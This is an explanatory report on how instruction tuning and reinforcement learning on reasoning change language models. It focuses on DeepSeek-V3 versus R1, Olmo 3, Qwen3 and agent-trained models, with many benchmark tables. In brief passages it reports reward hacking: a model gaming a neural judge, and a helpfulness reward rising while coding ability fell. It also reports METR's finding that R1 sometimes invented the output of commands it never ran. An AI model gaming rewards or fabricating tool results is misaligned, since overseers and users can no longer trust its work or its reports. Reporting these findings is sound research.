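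*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) describes a fairer test of problem-solving. The researchers tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 task-specific examples. The task-specific copies did far better than the LIMA copy on GSM8K and on questions that require combining several facts, so a thousand examples of good style don't bring out everything a base model can do. The ability may still have come from pretraining, since the task examples may have worked by bringing out a useful habit, such as writing out the steps.

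### What later models took over

Most of these techniques are now part of ordinary training. Released chat models have normally had instruction tuning, which includes training on conversations, and some form of preference tuning. They also tend to work through problems step by step without a special prompt. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes this reasoning as often "baked into" a model by instruction tuning. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a current model's prompt should therefore raise its score by far less than the 61 points it added on MultiArith in 2022.

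Pretrained bases have also changed since the early experiments. Olmo 3's mid-training included instructions and written reasoning, so its base had already been trained on much of what FLAN had to learn from tuning. Repeating those experiments on such a base would probably show a smaller gap between the base and the tuned model, even if the tuning were just as good.

LIMA's advice to choose high-quality tuning data has lasted better than its recipe of using only a thousand examples. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches it as a case of less being more. A thousand examples can turn a base model into a pleasant assistant, but developers who want strong mathematics and programming use far more. DeepSeek-AI, for example, tuned DeepSeek-V3 on 1.5 million records.

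Step-by-step reasoning no longer requires anything like 100 billion parameters. The smaller Olmo 3 Think, for example, has 7 billion. This is partly because small models now train on much more text. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which took up to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is not far below the 3.1 × 10^23 that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters. The old threshold therefore looks much less out of date when measured in compute.

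Reasoning training went further than any of these methods. Chain-of-thought prompting could only draw on reasoning a model could already write, and instruction tuning trained it to imitate answers from people or other models. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, a model can learn to write much longer solutions and check them. It then solves more problems, whereas tuning on human feedback had changed GPT-4's exam average by only 0.3 points.

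## DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1: one base, two models

DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Both models were built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, and R1's post-training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's full training. The pair is a good test of what reasoning training can do because DeepSeek-AI also published scores for the intermediate versions.

DeepSeek-AI made three models from this base. V3 had conventional post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on example answers followed by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning. R1 went through four stages that alternated between the two methods.

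DeepSeek-AI deliberately left fine-tuning out of R1-Zero's training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, human-written solutions often omit the steps in which the writer checks and revises the work, so a model that imitates them may not learn to check and revise its own work.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm it also used for V3. The model first wrote 16 answers to a question, with enough randomness that they differed. R1-Zero's prompt required reasoning followed by a final answer but included no guidance on how to reason.

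Fixed rules then score each answer. In mathematics, a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Answers that put the reasoning inside the required markers get a second reward, which has equal weight. DeepSeek-AI avoided using a neural network to judge answers to reasoning tasks, because in long training runs a model can learn to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

The next step compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose 2 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 follow the format. The format reward is then the same for every answer and drops out of the comparison. The mean of the remaining rewards is 2/16 = 0.125 and their standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331, so the advantages are

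right answer: (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ +2.65

wrong answer: (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38.

Each right answer gets a strong push up and each wrong one a weak push down. If 14 of the 16 answers were right instead, the right ones would get +0.38 and the wrong ones −2.65. The push is therefore strongest for rare successes on hard questions and rare mistakes on easy ones.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, compares the reward with a prediction from a second network. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and predicting the reward is especially hard when the model may revise its reasoning later in the answer. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it uses the group's average reward for the comparison.

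Finally, training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the group's average value of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i.

A_i is the advantage of answer i. The ratio ρ_i is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to make very large changes at once. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, ε was 10, so training stopped encouraging increases in a right answer's probability once it reached 11 times its original value. DeepSeek-AI found that a low limit stops the model from learning from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

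The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. With r as the answer's probability under the reference copy divided by its probability under the updated model,

D_i = r − log r − 1.

If an answer is twice as probable under the model as under the reference copy, r is 0.5 and D_i is about 0.19. DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001, so the penalty is about 0.0002, which is tiny compared with an advantage of 2.65. It also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The model could therefore move far from the base.

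R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 512 answers to 32 questions. If answers averaged 4,000 tokens, these settings support the low estimate of R1-Zero's compute, about 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain V3.

### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, compared with an average of 37.8% for human competitors. The base's initial success rate matters because GRPO needs at least one right answer in a group. A model that solves a question 15.6% of the time has a 1 − 0.844^16 ≈ 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, compared with under 2% for a model that solves it 0.1% of the time.

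The 62-point rise is larger than the gap between R1-Zero and V3 because it is measured from the base model with a bare prompt. V3 scored 39.2% after conventional tuning, about 39 points below R1-Zero.

R1-Zero improved most on hard problems. On the hardest of the MATH test's five levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. On the three easiest levels, it quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there.

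The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that words associated with checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", became five to seven times as common. Some of that increase may reflect longer answers. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and surged after step 8,000. The higher length limit introduced at step 8,200 may account for part of the surge.

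R1-Zero was unpleasant to use, however, because it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. It also scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, while the base model scored 58.6%.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek-AI designed R1's training to keep R1-Zero's reasoning while making the answers readable.

1. **A small set of examples.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of a few thousand problems. DeepSeek-AI kept the correct, readable ones, had V3 tidy them, and used human annotators to help give the reasoning a conversational style. It then fine-tuned the base on these examples to produce a version called Dev1.
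2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This used GRPO again, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the chain of reasoning that were in the right language. The result was Dev2.
3. **A large set of examples.** DeepSeek-AI sampled solutions from the model trained in stage 2 and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, including writing, translation and software engineering, and fine-tuned the original base on the combined set to produce Dev3.
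4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** The last 1,700 steps combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and produced R1.

Stage 3 started again from the base and trained Dev3 on Dev2's solutions, rather than continuing from Dev2's weights. This makes the stage a form of distillation between two models built on the same base.

In stage 4, DeepSeek-AI used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 steps. In an experiment with the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, as the model learned to raise its reward score at the expense of harder reasoning.

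### V3 and R1 compared

The table gives DeepSeek-AI's own results. All are percentages except Codeforces, which gives the share of human competitors that the model outperformed.

| Area | Test | V3 | R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | +40.6 |
| Mathematics | CNMO 2024 | 43.2 | 78.8 | +35.6 |
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | +7.1 |
| Code | Codeforces | 58.7 | 96.3 | +37.6 |
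| Code | LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 65.9 | +29.7 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | +12.4 |
| Academic knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 84.0 | +8.1 |
| Academic knowledge | MMLU | 88.5 | 90.8 | +2.3 |
| Factual recall | SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| Factual recall | Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0 | 63.7 | −4.3 |
| Software repair | SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 | +7.2 |
| Software repair | Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 53.3 | +3.7 |
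| Instructions | IF-Eval | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 |

CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The two SimpleQA tests consist of short questions about obscure facts. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects, and Aider-Polyglot tests whether it can edit code.

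R1 solved about 12 more of the 30 AIME questions than V3 did. If it also solved every question V3 solved, the standard error of the gap would be about 9 percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the gap. On AIME 2025, which came out after R1's training, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 questions (75%) and V3 solved 3.3 (22%), a wider gap than on the 2024 problems. R1's combined score on this test and the AMC 12, another recent contest, was high enough to qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, while V3's was only slightly above the human average.

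METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) similarly checks the science scores. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, gave V3 the original GPQA questions, paraphrased versions, and 18 questions that the test's creators had never published. V3 did about as well on the paraphrases as on the originals, and around 10% better on the unpublished questions. Its GPQA score therefore probably reflects real ability.

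It is less clear how much of the gap would remain if V3 could use as many tokens as R1. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. DeepSeek-AI tested majority voting as an alternative on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't use long reasoning. Voting over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The result suggests repeated short answers are a poor substitute for long reasoning, but V3 started from a much higher score and might have gained more.

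### Gains and reversals along the way

Scores for the intermediate versions show which training stages produced which gains.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
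| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| MMLU | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

The first two columns, R1-Zero and Dev1, are separate models trained from the same base. R1-Zero scores 75.8% on GPQA, while Dev1, the result of R1's first stage, scores 66.1%. This means that a few thousand tidy examples did less for science and mathematics than a long run of reinforcement learning, not that a model got worse with training. Only the steps from Dev1 to Dev2 and from Dev3 to R1 in the table continue training the same weights.

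Comparing Dev1 with Dev2 gives the cleanest measure of the effect of reasoning-focused reinforcement learning. Scores rose by 15 points on AIME, 6 on LiveCodeBench and 19 on Aider-Polyglot. On ArenaHard, where another model judges answers to difficult user requests, the score fell from 77.0% to 73.2%.

The step from Dev3 to R1 had nearly the opposite effect. AIME rose by less than 2 points, while ArenaHard rose by almost 17 and AlpacaEval, another test of which answers a judge prefers, rose by more than 25.

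R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA and on CNMO, where it got 78.8% against 88.1%. Making R1's reasoning more readable may have caused some of this loss. When DeepSeek-AI tested the language reward on a smaller model, the reward kept the reasoning in one language and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. This result is too limited to explain the whole difference.

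Scores varied more on Aider-Polyglot than on the other coding tests in the table, with 12.2% for R1-Zero and 53.3% for R1. V3 had already reached 49.6%, so most of the rise from R1-Zero to R1 only matched V3's score. R1-Zero probably scored so badly partly because Aider-Polyglot requires edits in a strict layout, and R1-Zero was poor at following instructions. It could clearly repair some software, since it slightly outscored V3 on SWE-bench Verified.

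MMLU scores hardly changed at any stage. The base model scored 87.1%, and all the later models scored between 88.5% and 91.2%. A comparison based on MMLU alone would have missed nearly all the differences between R1 and V3.

### Why checkable tasks improved most

Reinforcement learning needs reliable rewards, so DeepSeek-AI chose reasoning problems whose answers it could check. These included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

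The fine-tuning data in stage 3 was also mostly mathematics and code, which made up three quarters of the 800,000 examples. Those examples were much longer than the others, so they contained about 92% of the tokens.

A model's score on a test can also rise only if it starts low enough to leave room for improvement. On LiveCodeBench, R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy problems, so R1's advantage came from the medium ones, where the score rose from 59% to 83%, and the hard ones, where it doubled from 17% to 34%. The high starting score on MMLU also left little room for improvement, but on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, R1 beat V3 by 8 points.

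Among MMLU-Pro subjects, R1's largest gain over V3 was in engineering, from 65.0% to 81.1%. The second largest was in law, from 55.1% to 66.7%, which exceeded the gains in mathematics and physics even though R1's reinforcement learning on reasoning had no category for law. DeepSeek-AI suggests that longer reasoning may help the model understand questions outside science. If so, the benefit carries over from the tasks R1 was trained on.

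Longer reasoning helps less with factual recall. A model can work out a mathematical answer from what it knows, but it usually can't work out an obscure name or date that it never learned. This fits the small rise on SimpleQA and the fall on its Chinese version.

Software repair is checkable in principle, and DeepSeek-AI had 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real projects, each with tests that the corrected program had to pass. But running those tests slowed the whole training loop, so DeepSeek-AI did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering. The largest jump on Aider-Polyglot, from 25.6% to 44.8%, came with the fine-tuning in stage 3, which included software engineering examples. The modest gap between V3 and R1 on software repair therefore reflects what DeepSeek-AI trained on, and is weak evidence of how far such training could go.

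### Why the pair is not a clean experiment

V3's post-training used data from an R1-series model, so comparing V3 with R1 doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes this as a way to bring R1's checking and reflection into V3. In DeepSeek-AI's experiment on V2.5, such data added 8.6 points on MATH-500 and 6.3 on LiveCodeBench. If V3 gained a similar amount, the gap between V3 and R1 understates the effect of reasoning training.

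Besides using V3 to tidy R1-Zero's solutions, DeepSeek-AI used it to judge some of the answers for stage 3, write reasoning for some of the general requests, and compare pairs of answers for the helpfulness reward model. The company also trained R1 on part of V3's fine-tuning data. Some of R1's gains on general tasks may therefore depend on work already done for V3.

The base's pretraining data is another complication. DeepSeek-AI used web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add synthetic data. But the text included a lot of mathematics and code, so it contained many examples of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were both built on this base, so the data can't by itself explain the gap between them. It may explain why reinforcement learning worked so well, in which case the same training on another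 base could add much less.

To test whether reinforcement learning depends on pretraining data containing reasoning traces from o1-style models, DeepSeek-AI trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1 made long traces common. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore work without traces from o1-style models. Ordinary worked solutions may still have contributed a lot, since a base specialised in mathematics would have been trained on many of them.

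Other experiments suggest that the base matters. DeepSeek-AI first tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. DeepSeek-AI got substantial gains only with bases of 32 billion parameters or more. However, Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, so size can't be the only factor. The mathematics in its pretraining probably helped.

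### Independent evaluations

METR tested both models as agents, which issue commands, see the results and decide what to do next. The tasks included software engineering, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. METR timed human experts on most of them and estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time.

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports a small gap between the two models. R1 could handle tasks that took experts just over 35 minutes, and V3 could handle tasks that took just under 33. METR was surprised that the extra reasoning had helped so little.

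Results on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, were also close. R1 performed like a human expert at the 28th percentile when both had 16 hours, while METR had put V3 at the 24th percentile with 8 hours. The different time limits make the percentiles hard to compare. The R1 agent also used V3 to give feedback on its work, so its result partly reflects V3's capabilities.

METR tested the models again in June 2025 on a different set of tasks. It estimated 18.5 minutes for V3, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.8 to 34.7, and 26.9 minutes for R1, with an interval of 13.7 to 50.6. R1's estimate is 46% higher, but the intervals overlap so much that the size of the lead is very uncertain. R1 had a limit of 8 million tokens per attempt and V3 only 2 million, although METR expected that a higher limit wouldn't have helped V3 much.

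R1's weaknesses as an agent help explain why its lead in mathematics didn't carry over. METR found that it sometimes invented the output of a command it had never run, issued several commands when told to issue one, and failed to fix its own code after repeated attempts. V3 sometimes repeated the same failed action many times. METR thought basic post-training for agent work could improve both models significantly.

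The testing method may also have narrowed the gap. At each turn, METR's software had the model write a plan, propose six commands and rate each one twice before running the best. This gave V3 some of the planning and checking that R1 had learned to do in its own reasoning.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested R1 but has published no direct comparison with the original V3. Its September 2025 evaluation covered R1 and two later DeepSeek models. In results CAISI published that December, R1 scored 72.6% on GPQA and 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, slightly above DeepSeek-AI's figures of 71.5% and 84.0%. It scored 58.3% on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

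On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 25.4% for R1, about half the 49.2% that DeepSeek-AI reported. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, agent software and token budget. DeepSeek-AI used a method called Agentless, which leads the model through a fixed procedure and so avoids much of the agent work that R1 did badly in METR's tests. Comparing CAISI's score for R1 with DeepSeek-AI's 42.0% for V3 would make R1 look almost 17 points worse at software repair, although R1 scored about 7 points higher than V3 in DeepSeek-AI's own tests.

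## Other model families, and tasks done by agents

The 41-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on AIME 2024 is large but not unusual. In four comparisons from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, reasoning raised the score on the same test by 11 to 53 points. METR found V3 and R1 nearly level on long tasks done with tools, but other models trained from a shared starting point have differed widely in performance on such tasks.

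### Olmo 3 and Qwen3

Ettinger and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 models and several of Alibaba's Qwen models with the same software, sampling settings and 32,768-token limit. Each cell gives the percentage score for answering directly, then the score for reasoning before answering.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.3 / 71.6 | 67.8 / 80.6 | 27.9 / 80.8 | 75.4 / 86.3 |
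| ZebraLogic | 32.9 / 66.5 | 61.7 / 80.1 | 28.4 / 88.3 | 86.7 / 96.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.5 / 75.2 | 54.7 / 83.3 | 57.5 / 90.2 | 70.2 / 84.8 |
| MBPP+ | 60.2 / 64.7 | 65.1 / 68.3 | 67.9 / 70.6 | 69.0 / 66.2 |
| GPQA | 40.4 / 46.2 | 48.6 / 56.7 | 54.4 / 67.3 | 61.4 / 67.4 |
| MMLU | 69.1 / 77.8 | 80.9 / 86.4 | 85.8 / 88.8 | 88.7 / 90.1 |
| IFEval | 85.6 / 88.2 | 88.8 / 93.8 | 87.5 / 86.5 | 88.1 / 85.5 |
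| AlpacaEval 2 | 40.9 / 52.1 | 59.8 / 69.1 | 67.9 / 75.6 | 84.3 / 80.9 |
| Safety | 87.6 / 70.7 | 89.5 / 83.6 | 81.6 / 69.0 | 85.8 / 82.7 |

ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and MBPP+ is a set of short Python tasks. The Olmo columns compare Instruct with Think. Qwen3 32B is a single model that can switch between two modes, while the Qwen3-VL models, which also handle images, are separate models that probably share a base.

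Reasoning helped most with competition mathematics, logic puzzles and the harder programming problems. It made little difference on MBPP+, where scores changed by −2.8 to +4.5 points.

The reasoning version scored 3 to 17 points lower on safety in all four columns. Reasoning doesn't always lower the score, since the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B scored 82.9% with reasoning and 77.7% without. The Qwen models also scored slightly lower on IFEval when they reasoned. Repeated runs of that test had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so Qwen3 32B's one-point loss could easily be chance.

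The gap between the Olmo models is narrower at 32 billion parameters partly because Instruct also had a good deal of reasoning training. Its developers started with the model from Think's first stage, which had been fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples, most with written reasoning. They later gave it reinforcement learning on problems that included mathematics and code, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Instruct scored 12.7% on AIME 2024 after instruction tuning, 35.2% after preference tuning and 67.8% after reinforcement learning. Think would have led by 68 points instead of 13 if the developers had stopped at instruction tuning.

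Starting from Think's fine-tuning also helped on ordinary tasks. In an experiment with an intermediate version of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, it raised the average score on ten tests from 44.5% to 47.8%, and the answers stayed short.

Olmo 3.1 Think came from continuing the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think from 750 steps to 2,300. This took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, around 12% of the GPU time used for the main pretraining run. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, and the score on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%. The safety score rose from 68.8% to 83.6%, while the AlpacaEval score fell by 5 points. The developers stopped because they ran out of compute, before scores had fully levelled off.

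The 7-billion-parameter base model scored 40.0% on MATH and 66.9% on MMLU. The Instruct model scored 87.3% and 69.1%, and the Think model scored 95.1% and 77.8%. These comparisons are rough because the base model was tested with different prompts, but post-training raised scores far more on mathematics than on academic knowledge.

The 7-billion-parameter RL-Zero improved quickly on AIME for a few hundred steps and slowly after that. It came close to the results of DAPO, an earlier experiment that used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base and about ten times as many steps. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated the training with random rewards, no benchmark improved, so contamination is unlikely to explain RL-Zero's gains.

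### One model with two modes

Qwen3 32B has the widest AIME gap in the table, at 53 points between thinking and non-thinking modes. Both scores come from the same weights, so the gap must come from what the model writes before its answer, not from a difference in training. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that in non-thinking mode, the software places an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's turn, and the model answers immediately after it. Alibaba trained its larger Qwen3 models to do this by fine-tuning them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning.

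The direct mode isn't especially weak for its time. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the largest Qwen3 model beating OpenAI's GPT-4o on 18 of 23 benchmarks without using its thinking mode.

Alibaba soon went back to separate models. In July 2025, Willison noted that a new version of the largest Qwen3 model had dropped the switch and only answered directly. Alibaba's own figures showed a significant improvement over the earlier model. For the thinking-only counterpart, Qwen allowed 81,920 tokens per answer on hard tasks, two and a half times the limit in the Olmo tests. Published scores for such a pair therefore reflect both different training and very different amounts of inference compute.

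Other researchers have used the switch to find tasks on which reasoning adds little. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's rate of exact matches from 96.1% to 97.6%, but the starting rate left almost no room for improvement. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), average accuracy in translating English sentences into formal logic was the same in both modes. When the task was to compare candidate translations, reasoning made little difference to Qwen3-8B and sometimes lowered its score, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained up to 6 points.

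*Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that in Arabic tests, thinking helped with code but not with legal or medical questions. This evidence is weaker because it relies partly on comparing models from different generations, such as Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen2.5-72B.

### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on the same data

Released models usually differ in their training data as well as their training method. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) kept the data the same by training two copies of one Qwen base on a single dataset. They trained one copy to imitate full solutions through supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. They did this with two bases. The table gives the scores as percentages.

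| Test | Qwen3 4B base | Supervised | Reinforcement | Qwen2.5 7B base | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

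Both methods greatly improved MATH-500 scores, with reinforcement learning ahead by 8.6 points on one base and 2.2 on the other. The methods differed more outside mathematics. On five tests of science and general knowledge, supervised tuning lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on four and the 7-billion-parameter model's score on all five. Reinforcement learning lowered only one of the ten scores, by 1.5 points.

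Some of these numbers probably reflect the answer format more than knowledge. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so the 4-billion-parameter base scored at chance level. It very likely knew some of the answers, since Ettinger and colleagues measured 84.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base. The supervised version of Qwen2.5 7B, whose score fell from 77.6% to 30.1%, may have forgotten facts or stopped giving answers that the grader could parse. On AIME 2024, the difference between 13.3% and 26.7% is only four questions.

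The experiment holds the data constant but not necessarily the compute, since reinforcement learning normally needs more. The results are still good evidence that two models with the same base and the same training problems can differ by tens of points.

Shi and colleagues also compared the models internally. They used a sparse crosscoder, a tool that describes the internal activity of several models as combinations of one shared set of features. For each feature, they calculated

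‖W_tuned‖ / (‖W_base‖ + ‖W_tuned‖),

where W_tuned and W_base are the feature's contributions to reconstructing the activity of each model. A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that it is specific to the tuned model.

Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes throughout the run. The researchers found a small set of features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on problems that it solved and the base model did not. Switching these features off made the trained model worse, and strengthening them in the base model made it better, even on new tasks.

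### Medical tests and population statistics

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, including exam questions, calculations and open-ended clinical cases. Reasoning post-training generally improved performance, except in Mistral's Ministral models, and larger reasoning budgets gave almost steady gains. The effect of reasoning post-training therefore depends on the model and the training recipe, even within one subject.

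The study ranks models by a weighted average of how often each one beats the others. Qwen3 4B with thinking had a win rate of 0.483, above the average of 0.455 for the next size class up. Olmo 3 7B Instruct had 0.362, slightly below the average for the smallest class. These two have different bases, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of post-training alone. Warner and colleagues also found that models with extra medical training beat the general models they came from on nearly every benchmark.

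Instruction tuning barely changes some kinds of knowledge. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know how traits are distributed in the American population. For example, they asked models whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and compared the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no" with the results of a national survey. A score of 0 means the model does no better than a simple baseline such as equal probabilities, and 100 means its answers are statistically indistinguishable from the survey.

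The best models averaged 22 on the simpler questions of this kind, and 41 when the researchers asked for the probability directly. Instruction tuning made no substantial difference overall, improving some base models and making others worse. Even fine-tuning on samples from the surveys gave only a limited benefit.

### Seven agents from Qwen3-32B

Post-training can change more when a model works with tools, because the model has to choose actions, read the results and recover from mistakes. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-32B with six models that different groups had trained from it. They trained their own model, OpenThinkerAgent-32B, by supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 recorded runs of a teacher model working through tasks.

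| Test | Qwen3-32B | OpenThinkerAgent-32B | Range across all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1 | 54.0 | 29.1–54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 26.2 | 4.9–26.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 28.9 | 32.4 | 17.3–32.4 |
| BFCL-Parity | 68.3 | 85.9 | 68.3–85.9 |
| MedAgentBench | 6.8 | 47.8 | 6.8–62.6 |
| GAIA-127 | 9.7 | 23.6 | 8.7–23.6 |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal | 9.3 | 44.0 | 9.3–44.0 |
| Average | 22.8 | 44.8 | 22.8–44.8 |

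In Terminal-Bench, a model carries out tasks by typing commands, and BFCL tests whether it calls software functions correctly. The last two agent tests with large gains, MedAgentBench and FinanceAgent, involve medical records and financial research. Raoof and colleagues did not use either one when developing their training data, so the gains on them are not simply the result of tuning the recipe to the test.

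All six trained models had a higher average than Qwen3-32B, but four scored lower on Aider-Polyglot. The researchers ran each model in two versions of the agent software and reported the better score, which makes unfamiliar software a less likely explanation for the low scores.

A second experiment shows how much the choice of training tasks affects performance. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-8B on 95 sources of tasks, using 10,000 recorded runs and the same training settings each time. Each fine-tuning took about 160 GPU-hours. The resulting models scored between 0% and 32.3% on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

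The best source of training data for one test was often not the best for another. A model trained on synthetic software repairs scored 32.3% on the SWE-bench problems and 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while one trained on questions from a forum for computer users scored 13.3% and 10.9%. Both models had the same base and number of training examples, and their training compute was similar, so the amount of compute added after pretraining explains almost none of the difference between them.

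### SWE-2 and DaisyRose

Qwen3-32B started out weak at agent tasks, so it had a lot of room to improve. Two releases from late 2026 provide a test of whether further training still helps models that are already good at these tasks.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model built from Kimi K3, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding agents. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes a similar project that started from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The scores below are the developers' own.

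| Models | Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 to SWE-2 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2 | 50.0 | +5.8 |
| | DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5 | 73.0 | +4.5 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 | +4.5 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B to DaisyRose | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 5.6 | 12.0 | +6.4 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 75.5 | +2.5 |
| | DeepSWE 1.1 | 42.2 | 46.2 | +4.0 |
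| | SWE-Bench Pro v2 | 91.3 | 94.7 | +3.4 |
| | IFBench | 79.5 | 82.4 | +2.9 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 89.2 | 90.7 | +1.5 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | 33.9 | 34.3 | +0.4 |

Cognition trained SWE-2 to be cheaper as well as better. The reward for each attempt was

R = S − λ_e × C,

where S is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, C is its cost, and λ_e is a penalty that depends on the effort level e chosen by the user. A single training run covered all the effort levels. The benchmark gains therefore show only part of what the training changed.

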